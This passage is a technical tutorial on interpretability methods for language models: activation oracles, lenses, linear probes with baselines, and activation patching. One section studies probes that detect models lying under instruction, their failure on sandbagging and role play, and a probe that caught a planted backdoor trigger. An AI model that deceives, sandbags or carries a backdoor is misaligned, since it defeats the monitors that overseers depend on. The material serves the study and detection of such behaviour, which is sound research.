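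A follow-up, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), found faults in the LatentQA data and in one of the oracles' training tasks. It proposed better conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and a stronger inserted signal. It also found that oracles trained further on narrow tasks consistently did no better than a simple linear probe, so a probe is the better choice for a yes-or-no question about an activation.

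Natural language autoencoders learn to describe activations without being given prepared answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One turns an activation into a text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. A description is scored by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. On a benchmark where AI agents have to find out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines, sometimes even without seeing the model's training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and according to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible.

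Anyone can try the method in a browser with Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes activations from layer 53 of Llama 70B and layer 41 of Gemma 27B. The site also hosts a version for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. This version's developers found it surprisingly good on simple concepts but could not get it to show the model planning a rhyme.

The main worry about all these methods is that the description may not come from what the model was computing. Suppose an oracle receives an activation from "The capital of Australia is" and describes it as representing Canberra. The oracle may have found Canberra in the activation, or it may have recovered the words "capital of Australia" and worked out the answer itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this second case text inversion. These methods can also produce details that are in neither the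 activation nor the text.

Reconstructing an activation from its description doesn't rule out text inversion. The activation depends entirely on the text up to that point, so a description that only repeats the text could allow a very good reconstruction.

Prompts that the model gets wrong make a better test. If the model outputs "Sydney" and the oracle still outputs "Canberra", the oracle is probably relying on its own knowledge. It also helps to give a language model the surrounding text without the activation and ask it the same question. If it does as well as the oracle, the activation added nothing that the experimenter can detect. Inserting an activation from an unrelated prompt shows how readily the oracle makes things up.

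### When answers appear, and in which language

In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens shows little of interest in the first third of the layers. It then shows words for the topic and for intermediate steps, until the last few layers, where it mostly shows the next token. Intermediate results can appear in the order they are calculated. When Claude Opus 4.5 solved "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top rank about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

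But a result such as "the answer appears at layer 29" depends partly on the lens. When both lenses were applied to the same activations from the prompt about Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" at a much earlier layer than the logit lens showed anything sensible. A result should therefore always name the lens along with the layer.

The same problem affects the best-known finding from lenses, that multilingual models use English as an intermediate step. Wendler and colleagues, in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), gave Llama 2 models prompts in other languages with a single correct next word and applied the logit lens. In the middle layers, the English word for the answer was more probable than the word in the correct language, which became more probable only near the final layers. They concluded that the models work with concepts represented closer to English than to other languages, a weaker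 claim than saying the models translate everything into English.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). In the middle layers, the lens showed "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, 大. When they swapped the two English words for "long" and "longer" in the activations, the answer changed to 长, the Chinese for "long", so the lens had picked up something the model used to produce its answer.

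There are still reasons for caution. Lenses can only show single tokens, and in many vocabularies English words are more often single tokens than words of other languages, so a concept that belongs to no language would tend to appear as an English word. The vectors for "big" and 大 may also overlap, so that swapping one partly swaps the other. One line of code can check the angle between them. The result can also depend on the lens. In *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial that uses a model with 0.8 billion parameters, the Jacobian lens ranked "season" and "summer" near the top in the middle layers for the French prompt "La saison après l'été est l'", while the logit lens ranked both around 1,000th or lower. This is only one prompt, but the logit lens alone could have led to the opposite conclusion.

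Whether a model favours English internally is a good question for a first project with Qwen, because its vocabulary has many Chinese words as single tokens. One can give a Qwen model the same fifty questions in Chinese and in English, and plot the logits of both answer words at every layer. If the model favours English whatever the prompt's language, the English word should lead in the middle layers for both sets of questions. If it works in the prompt's language, the word in that language should lead. A comparison between European languages needs answer words that are spelled differently in each. The French for "big" is "grand", which is also an English word, so finding "grand" with the lens doesn't show which language the model is using.

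## Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression fitted to a model's activations. It can test for any property the experimenter can label, whereas a lens can only display properties that have a word in the vocabulary. Fitting a probe takes seconds on a laptop. Most of the work is choosing texts and baselines so that a good score is evidence that the activations encode the property.

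### From labelled texts to a test score

Suppose we want to know whether GPT-2 small still represents whether the subject is singular or plural at the last token before the verb. To make training texts with known answers, we can put 25 nouns, each in the singular and the plural, into four templates: "The ___ near the painter", "The ___ near the painters", "The ___ behind the curtain" and "The ___ behind the curtains". This gives 200 texts, half with plural subjects. The second noun's number has to vary independently of the subject's. If the two always matched, the probe could classify every text correctly from the second noun alone.

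The next choice is which token position to probe. It has to come after the words that determine the property, because a position has no access to later text. Here the last token is the natural choice, since the model predicts the verb there. For a property of a whole sentence, the full stop often works better than the last word. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, predicted the dates of news headlines noticeably better after adding a full stop and probing there. One can start with a middle layer and try the others later.

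The test texts should use different wording from the training texts. They could be 60 texts made by putting 15 new nouns, each in singular and plural, into "The ___ from the museum" and "The ___ from the museums". A random split could put "The lamps near the painter" in the training set and "The lamps behind the curtain" in the test set, and the probe could then classify the second correctly from the word "lamps" alone. Gurnee and Tegmark likewise kept all songs, films and books by the same creator on the same side of the split.

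With the model already loaded, and the labels stored as arrays of zeros and ones, the rest is short:

```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression

def last_token(texts, layer):
    rows = []
    for text in texts:
        _, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)
        rows.append(cache[f"blocks.{layer}.hook_out"][0, -1].detach().cpu().numpy())
    return np.stack(rows)

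X, X_test = last_token(train_texts, 6), last_token(test_texts, 6)

mean, scale = X.mean(0), X.std(0)                 # from the training texts only
probe = LogisticRegression(C=0.01, max_iter=2000).fit((X - mean) / scale, y)
print("logistic regression", probe.score((X_test - mean) / scale, y_test))

mu1, mu0 = X[y == 1].mean(0), X[y == 0].mean(0)
score = (X_test - (mu1 + mu0) / 2) @ (mu1 - mu0)
print("difference of means", ((score > 0) == y_test).mean())
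```

Training a probe on every layer gives a curve of scores, which is more informative than the best score alone. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) resampled the data to estimate where probes peak in Gemma 3 models. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the 95% interval for the best layer ran from 14.5% to 98.4% of the model's depth. When many layers score almost equally well, which one comes out on top is largely luck. Anyone who needs a single layer should choose it on a separate validation set, because the best of many test scores tends to overstate how well the probe performs.

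### Logistic regression or difference of means

Logistic regression learns a vector *w* and a number *b* and turns the activation *h* into a probability:

$$p(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights:

$$-\sum_i\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

In the code, a smaller `C` means a larger penalty λ. If you rescale the activations first, as above, you have to divide *w* by the same scale to get a direction in the original activations.

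Difference of means needs no training. It subtracts the average activation of one class from the average of the other and uses the result as the direction:

$$d=\mu_1-\mu_0,\qquad \text{score}(h)=d\cdot\Big(h-\frac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2}\Big)$$

The two methods can give different directions even on perfect data, as Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain. Take activations of two numbers, in which truth has the direction (1, 0), with strength 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A second feature, "about a city", has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5 or −5. There are four kinds of statement:

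| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | (4, 4) | 8 | 0.8 |
| True, not about a city | (−2, −4) | −4 | 0.8 |
| False, about a city | (2, 4) | 4 | −0.8 |
| False, not about a city | (−4, −4) | −8 | −0.8 |

The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so difference of means gives (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. Used as a classifier, it gets two of the four examples wrong because the topic also affects the score. Logistic regression with a negligible penalty gives (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the topic direction, and gets all four right. But adding that vector to an activation raises truth by 1.25 and also lowers "about a city" by 0.75.

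Logistic regression is better for classifying texts like those it was trained on, and difference of means is better for finding a direction to add or remove. Difference of means also has no settings to tune, which helps when there are only a few dozen examples. Marks and Tegmark found that on Llama 2 13B and 70B it transferred to new datasets about as well as logistic regression, though it did less well on the 7B model.

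One can also correct the difference of means for such leaks by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary within each class. With 200 texts and 768 dimensions, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so one must first add a small constant to each entry on its diagonal.

For a property that is a number, such as a year, the counterpart is ridge regression. If *A* holds one activation per row and *Y* the true values, the weights are

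$$\hat W=(A^{\top}A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}Y$$

### What a score has to beat

Training accuracy is not evidence of a learned feature here, because the probe can fit any labelling of the training texts. The 200 training activations form a matrix *X* with 200 rows and 768 columns. If no row is a weighted sum of the others, the equation *Xw* = *y* has a solution for every *y*, since there are 200 independent equations and 768 unknowns. Even if coin flips decide whether each text is labelled +1 or −1, solving for *w* gives a probe that reproduces every label. Similarly, a straight line can separate three red or blue points on a sheet of paper by colour, whichever colour each one is, unless the points all lie on one line.

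The quickest check is to shuffle the training labels, refit the probe and test it on the real test labels. The accuracy should be close to 50%. With 60 test texts, one standard error is about 6.5 points, so 58% on a single shuffle isn't alarming, but an average of 58% over fifty shuffles would point to a mistake in the pipeline.

Shuffling labels within groups is sometimes a better control. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat it, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B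 and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the painter example, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels within each template.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to measure how much of a probe's score comes from memorising words, which shuffling doesn't measure. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so "dog" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe can only learn these labels by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task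 minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task. The large nonlinear probe does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. This is the main reason to start with a linear probe. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may only mean that a probe can recognise words more easily there.

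*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like real language: "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, and the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another measure, which accounts for both how accurately the probe predicts the labels and how much effort it takes to extract them. For a first project, a control task is easier to build and explain. Its test words must also appear in the training set, because a random label for a new word is unpredictable.

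A bag-of-words baseline trains the same classifier on word counts, without a language model. If it matches the probe's accuracy, word counts are enough to tell the texts apart and the activations add nothing. In the painter example, the baseline should score about 50%, because the test nouns don't appear in the training data and nothing in the word counts marks "lamps" as plural. With a random split, it could score close to 100%.

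The last baseline is the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. It often does better than expected, because random weights still preserve a good deal of information about the input words.

### A board game and the wrong labels

The best-known probing result shows how much probing depends on the choice of labels. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs. The model received only lists of moves, such as "C5, D6", without the rules or a picture of the board. It still learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%.

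Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to test whether the model kept track of the board. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer. They were wrong on 27–29% on an untrained copy of the model, so training had added little information that a linear probe could extract. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but nonlinearly.

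A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced the black and white labels with "mine" for discs belonging to the player whose turn it was and "theirs" for the opponent's. Linear probes on the same model reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75% for black and white.

The probe failed on colours because the players take turns, so a black disc that stays put is "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next. Suppose the model represents "mine" with strength +1 and "theirs" with −1. Then black and white discs each have strength +1 on half the moves and −1 on the other half. Their averages are the same, so a linear probe can't distinguish them. It can still detect empty squares. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that gets those right and guesses the colour of the rest should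 score about 53% + 23.5% = 76.5%, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study, found almost the same accuracies with "mine" and "yours". The untrained baselines are less consistent. Nanda and colleagues report only about 35% accuracy, far below Li and colleagues' figure and below the accuracy of calling every square empty, so the two papers probably computed the baseline differently.

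If a linear probe fails, it's worth trying other labels for the same facts before concluding that the model lacks the information or represents it nonlinearly. Labels relative to the current speaker, sentence or position are good candidates, since the model makes its prediction from that point in the text.

### Places and dates

Probes can also recover quantities. Gurnee and Tegmark ran tens of thousands of names through Llama 2 models, saved the activation at the last token of each name, and used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude for places, and dates for people, works and headlines. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the probe accounts for, on held-out names. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

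| Model | World places | US places | New York City places | Historical figures | Songs, films, books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better than linear ones. Adding a prompt that asked for the location also made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the predictions clearly worse.

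These numbers don't yet show that the model has a map. If it only represented which country a place is in, with one direction per country, a probe could still assign the coordinates of central France to the French direction, those of central Kenya to the Kenyan direction, and so on. The probe would place every city at the centre of its country and score well, but the geography would come entirely from the probe's training labels.

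Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether their probes generalized by leaving one country at a time out of the training data. For each place in that country, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. An error of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Leaving out a century of historical figures made almost no difference (0.115 against 0.119).

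So the model represents more than country names, but what it represents may be coarser than coordinates, such as a hierarchy of regions. Gurnee and Tegmark call the evidence from the missing countries weak, which seems right for places, but the evidence for dates is stronger. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later fitted curves and surfaces to the same kinds of data in Llama 2 7B, which suggests that a straight direction may capture only part of the structure.

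### True and false statements

It is harder to test whether a model represents the truth of a statement, because true statements also tend to sound more plausible. Marks and Tegmark built several sets of simple statements, each with its own topic and template, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and added "not" to some of them. Llama 2 70B gives true statements about cities a higher probability than false ones (a correlation of 0.85), but for the negated versions the correlation is −0.63. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. A probe that detects plausibility will therefore fail on negated statements, and one trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the sets.

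Probes trained on number comparisons did much better. On Llama 2 13B and 70B, they correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words, which had a different topic and template from the training data. It mattered that the probes were trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 13B model, the two kinds separated into true and false along opposite directions, so a probe trained on one kind could pick up something that reverses on the other. In the 70B model, they separated along a shared direction. It's generally a good idea to include the opposite of each statement in the training data.

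All these statements are uncontroversial, so the experiment can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". It also doesn't explain why a model trained to predict text should have a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so knowing whether a text has been accurate so far helps predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer toy model memorised individual associations within a few steps, and only much later separated true from false linearly.

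### Deception probes outside their training data

Since 2025, much of this work has shifted to detecting when a model is lying. Researchers usually have a model answer questions under an honest system prompt and under one that tells it to lie, then train a probe on the activations. Kumar reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reached an AUROC of 0.999 on Llama 3.3 70B. Kumar's own probes scored at least 0.998 on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

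But it isn't clear that such probes detect lying. In 29–41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer although its prompt told it to lie. The probes scored these examples as high as real lies, so they had probably learned to recognise the instruction. A bag-of-words baseline scored only about 0.55 on the two smaller models, so it would not have revealed the problem. The system prompt affects the activations even when the answer's wording shows no sign of it. The examples in which the model was told to lie but didn't revealed the problem, and any project on a property like this should include a similar group.

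The probes transferred poorly between kinds of deception. The 27B probe trained on factual lies had an AUROC of 0.460 on deceptive role play and 0.147 on cases where the model contradicted its own apparent belief. In the second case, the probe did much worse than guessing, ranking the honest answer as more deceptive about 85% of the time. Using a layer that suited the new data didn't help.

Changes of style, such as answers in the voice of a pirate or a child, also brought the 27B probe down to chance. Adding four styles to the training data raised the average to 0.983 on four other styles. Kumar, in a single-author preprint, attributes the failure under new styles to narrow training data. The result supports that explanation, but it is not evidence about new kinds of deception.

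The preprint also argues that deception isn't a single direction, since the largest principal component (the direction along which the activations vary most) scored only 0.61–0.80. That doesn't follow, because a linear probe for two classes is itself a single direction, and it scored 0.998. The failures to transfer are better evidence, because they suggest that different kinds of deception have different directions.

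*Rift* (2026) reports that probes transferred perfectly between lies about geography, science and history on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. But this was an easy test, because there were only 12 facts per topic and the lies shared a template. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template rather than anything about lying.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, improved how well deception probes transfer to new data on Llama 3.1 8B. They split the activations into principal components and had a language model look at the texts that scored highest and lowest on each one. They then trained the probe on only the components that seemed to concern deception in general. This closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained directly on the test data for a set of insider-trading reports, but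 only 25% for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The components that ordinary probes relied on most seemed to reflect surface features of the training texts.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Even if a probe transfers perfectly, the model may not use the information the probe detects. That doesn't matter for some purposes, such as raising an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a planted backdoor that made it misbehave when a trigger appeared. MacDiarmid and colleagues detected the trigger with an AUROC above 0.99, using the difference of means between "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. A claim about how a model works requires more evidence, and Barez and colleagues don't count probing on its own as mechanistic interpretability.

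Researchers usually test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by intervening on the probed direction. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes that direction from the activation. If the model then does worse at the task, it was relying on something along that direction. If its performance doesn't change, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. The removal can also be incomplete or damage other features, so neither result is conclusive by itself.

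Marks and Tegmark added the direction instead. They scaled it to turn the average false statement into the average true one, added it to activations of false statements about Spanish words, and measured how far the model moved towards answering "TRUE". A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as confidently true. These are the results for Llama 2 13B:

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
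|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The probes for truth had very similar accuracy on these statements, but the directions from difference of means had a much larger effect on the model's answers. This gap was smaller on the 70B model. In the last row, a direction learned from likely and unlikely text, without any labels for truth, had nearly as much effect as the one learned from cities. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 for statements about Spanish words, so the intervention shows that the model uses something along the direction, but doesn't establish that it is truth.

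Othello allows a stricter test, because the rules determine exactly which moves are legal after a disc changes color. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "theirs" direction for one square to the model's activations, then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors per position without the intervention and 0.10 with it, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones.

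## Activation patching

Activation patching runs a model on two matched prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. Unlike the interventions on truth and Othello boards, it doesn't need a direction found by probing, so it can show which parts of a model affect an answer before anyone knows how those parts represent information.

### One patch on the name task

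The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the correct continuation becomes "John". Both prompts have 15 tokens, including the start token, and they differ only at position 10.

Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. Then run it on the corrupted prompt twice, once as it is and once with a single activation overwritten by its clean counterpart. The model computes everything after that point from the changed activation. If LD is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the effect of the patch is

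$$\text{effect}=\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. A negative score means the patch pushed the model further towards "John".

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* does this with eight prompts of the same kind. The average logit difference is 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones, which are the same eight sentences with the answers swapped. If a patch brings the difference to 1.42, its effect is (1.42 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 4.97 / 7.10 = 0.70.

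Scores around 0.5 need a closer look because they correspond to a logit difference of zero, and Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that simply setting all the logits to zero would achieve that. Printing the two logits separately helps, since a patch that brings in the right answer should raise the "Mary" logit, while one that only does damage may just lower the "John" logit.

The following code patches the residual stream at every layer and position, using the model and the token numbers for the two names from before:

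```python
import torch
torch.set_grad_enabled(False)

clean = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
corrupted = "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

def diff(logits):
    return (logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]).item()

clean_logits, clean_cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)
high, low = diff(clean_logits), diff(model(corrupted))

effect = torch.zeros(12, 15)
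for layer in range(12):
    name = f"blocks.{layer}.hook_in"
    for pos in range(15):
        def patch(act, hook):
            act = act.clone()
            act[:, pos] = clean_cache[name][:, pos]
            return act
        logits = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted, fwd_hooks=[(name, patch)])
        effect[layer, pos] = (diff(logits) - low) / (high - low)
```

The map takes 12 × 15 = 180 patched runs, plus the two original runs. Some of its values are known in advance, which makes the code easy to test. Positions 0 to 9 must score 0 at every layer, because they come before the changed word and so have the same activations in both runs. Position 10 must score 1 at layer 0, where the patch undoes the only difference between the prompts.

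In the demo, almost all of the effect is at the second occurrence of the name (position 10) until layers 7 and 8, where it moves to the last token. The map shows where the information about the second name goes, but not what the model does with it. The model could detect at position 10 that the name is a repeat and pass that on, or it could pass on the name and compare it with the others at the last token. Nanda notes that both would be consistent with this map.

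To narrow things down, one can patch the output of one attention head at a time, across all positions. GPT-2 small has 12 × 12 = 144 heads, so this takes 144 patched runs, or 2,160 to test each position separately. Heads are labeled by layer and then head number, both counted from 0, so 8.10 is head 10 in layer 8. The important heads in the demo fell into three groups: 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 early on; 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 in the middle; and 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10 near the end.

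A head's output depends on where it attends and what it copies from there, and one can patch the two separately. Patching only the attention weights had large effects for the early and late heads, while patching only the values mattered for the middle heads. This suggests that the middle heads attend to the same place in both runs but copy different information from it.

### What each direction of copying can prove

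Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run, as above, and tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run and tests whether an activation is necessary for the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two small circuits to show that these tests can give different results.

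Both circuits have components A and B, which feed into C, and only C affects the output directly. C needs both A and B in the AND circuit, but either one is enough in the OR circuit.

| Circuit | Denoising one component | Noising one component |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | Only C restores the answer | A, B or C each break it |
| C = A OR B | A, B or C each restore the answer | Only C breaks it |

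Restoring A in the AND circuit does nothing because B is still corrupted, and corrupting A in the OR circuit does nothing because B still works. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss two of the three components.

Their example of an AND circuit is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron is enough to recover "Prize", because its clean activation already reflects everything that came before it. Restoring only the head doesn't help, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising finds the neuron, the head and both words.

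The corrupted prompt also determines what the experiment can find. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" changes the right answer from "Mary", the first name, to "John", the second. With "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the answer also changes to "John" but is still the first name. A component that only tracks the position of the answer should have an effect with the first corrupted prompt and none with the second. Neither prompt would reveal the components that recognise that a name should come next, because they do the same thing in all three sentences.

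Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes like these for exploring. To confirm a whole circuit, they recommend a wider range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The experimenter then corrupts all the components outside the proposed circuit simultaneously and checks whether the model can still do the task.

### Removing a component

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. Suppose a head writes 11 along some direction when the answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John". Zero ablation sets this value to 0, which also removes the constant part of 10. Later layers may rely on that constant, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the names. Mean ablation sets the value to the average, 10, which removes the information about the name and keeps the constant. Resample ablation takes the value from another prompt at random,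 so later layers only receive 9 or 11, which are values they normally get.

The average can itself be unusual, since this head never writes exactly 10. Resampling avoids that problem but adds randomness, so researchers should repeat it with many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching from a corrupted prompt to zero or mean ablation, because it changes one chosen detail and tends to keep the activations closer to normal.

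### The circuit behind the name task

The name task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which calls it indirect object identification. The paper explains GPT-2 small's behaviour on the task with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Across 100,000 sentences, the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

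Patching a head normally changes every later layer, so a large effect doesn't show whether the head acts on the output directly or through another head. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which lets the changed activation reach only a chosen target. They started at the output and worked backwards. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, such as "Alice and Bob … Carol".

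"Interpretability in the Wild" began with the heads in GPT-2 small that directly affect the logits. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference, while 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it. The paper then looked for heads that affect the queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which determine where those heads attend, and found four. Another round of path patching identified the heads that supply information to those four.

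| Class | Main heads | What they do | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last token to the right name and copy it | They put 0.59 of their attention on it on average |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to | With the sign of their output reversed, they copy names 98% of the time |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name | Patching them shifts attention to that name |
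| Duplicate token heads | 3.0 and another | Attend from the second occurrence of a name to the first | They do the same with random tokens |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9 | Attend from the second occurrence to the token after the first | They also continue repeated random sequences |
| Previous token heads | Two heads | Pass information about each token to the next position | They mainly attend to the previous token |
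| Backup name movers | Eight heads | Take over when the name movers are missing | They emerged only after the name movers' removal |

Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy whatever they attend to. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, applied a name mover's value and output matrices, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

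"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the repeated name itself or the position where it first appeared. Changing the position signal from the duplicate token and induction heads had at least 88% as much effect as patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% as much. So these earlier heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John", which the name movers then use to avoid that token.

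To measure the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full model's performance, Wang and colleagues replaced all attention-head outputs outside the circuit with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, so it kept 87% of the performance.

Faithfulness alone can't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses. If a model had two identical mechanisms and needed only one, either of them would be perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness. For a set of heads *K*, they removed *K* from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results:

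$$\text{incompleteness}(K)=\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

where *C* is the circuit, *M* the full model and *F* the average logit difference. The value stayed small when *K* was random or consisted of a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst sets found values up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is still missing something. The last test, minimality, found that every head in the circuit had some effect, though for some it was only about 1% of the logit difference.

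If this explanation is right and the model avoids repeated names, it should do worse when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, so that both names appeared twice. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing about the circuit.

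A bigger gap is that the circuit doesn't explain what the later MLPs contribute. The model could still do the task with any single MLP removed, except the first, but it failed with all the later ones removed together.

Accuracy figures for this task aren't always comparable. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small an accuracy of 79.7%, far below 99.3%. A stricter definition of accuracy could explain the gap, because the right name is often more likely than the other name without being the most likely next token, which may be "the" or "them".

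### How much the choices matter

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied the corrupted prompt and the score to see how much the results changed. Besides swapping words, they added random noise to the embeddings of the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Noise is convenient because it doesn't require a second prompt of the same length, but it creates inputs that the model never saw in training.

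On 500 name-task prompts, patching identified different sets of heads depending on whether the prompts were corrupted with noise or by swapping names. The sets differed because the two corruptions affected the name mover heads differently. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping the names switched which name they attended to, but noise split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads brought the score to 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. One duplicate token head seemed to hurt performance under noise, although it normally helps.

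Noise therefore seems to break parts of the mechanism as well as remove the information about the names. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible.

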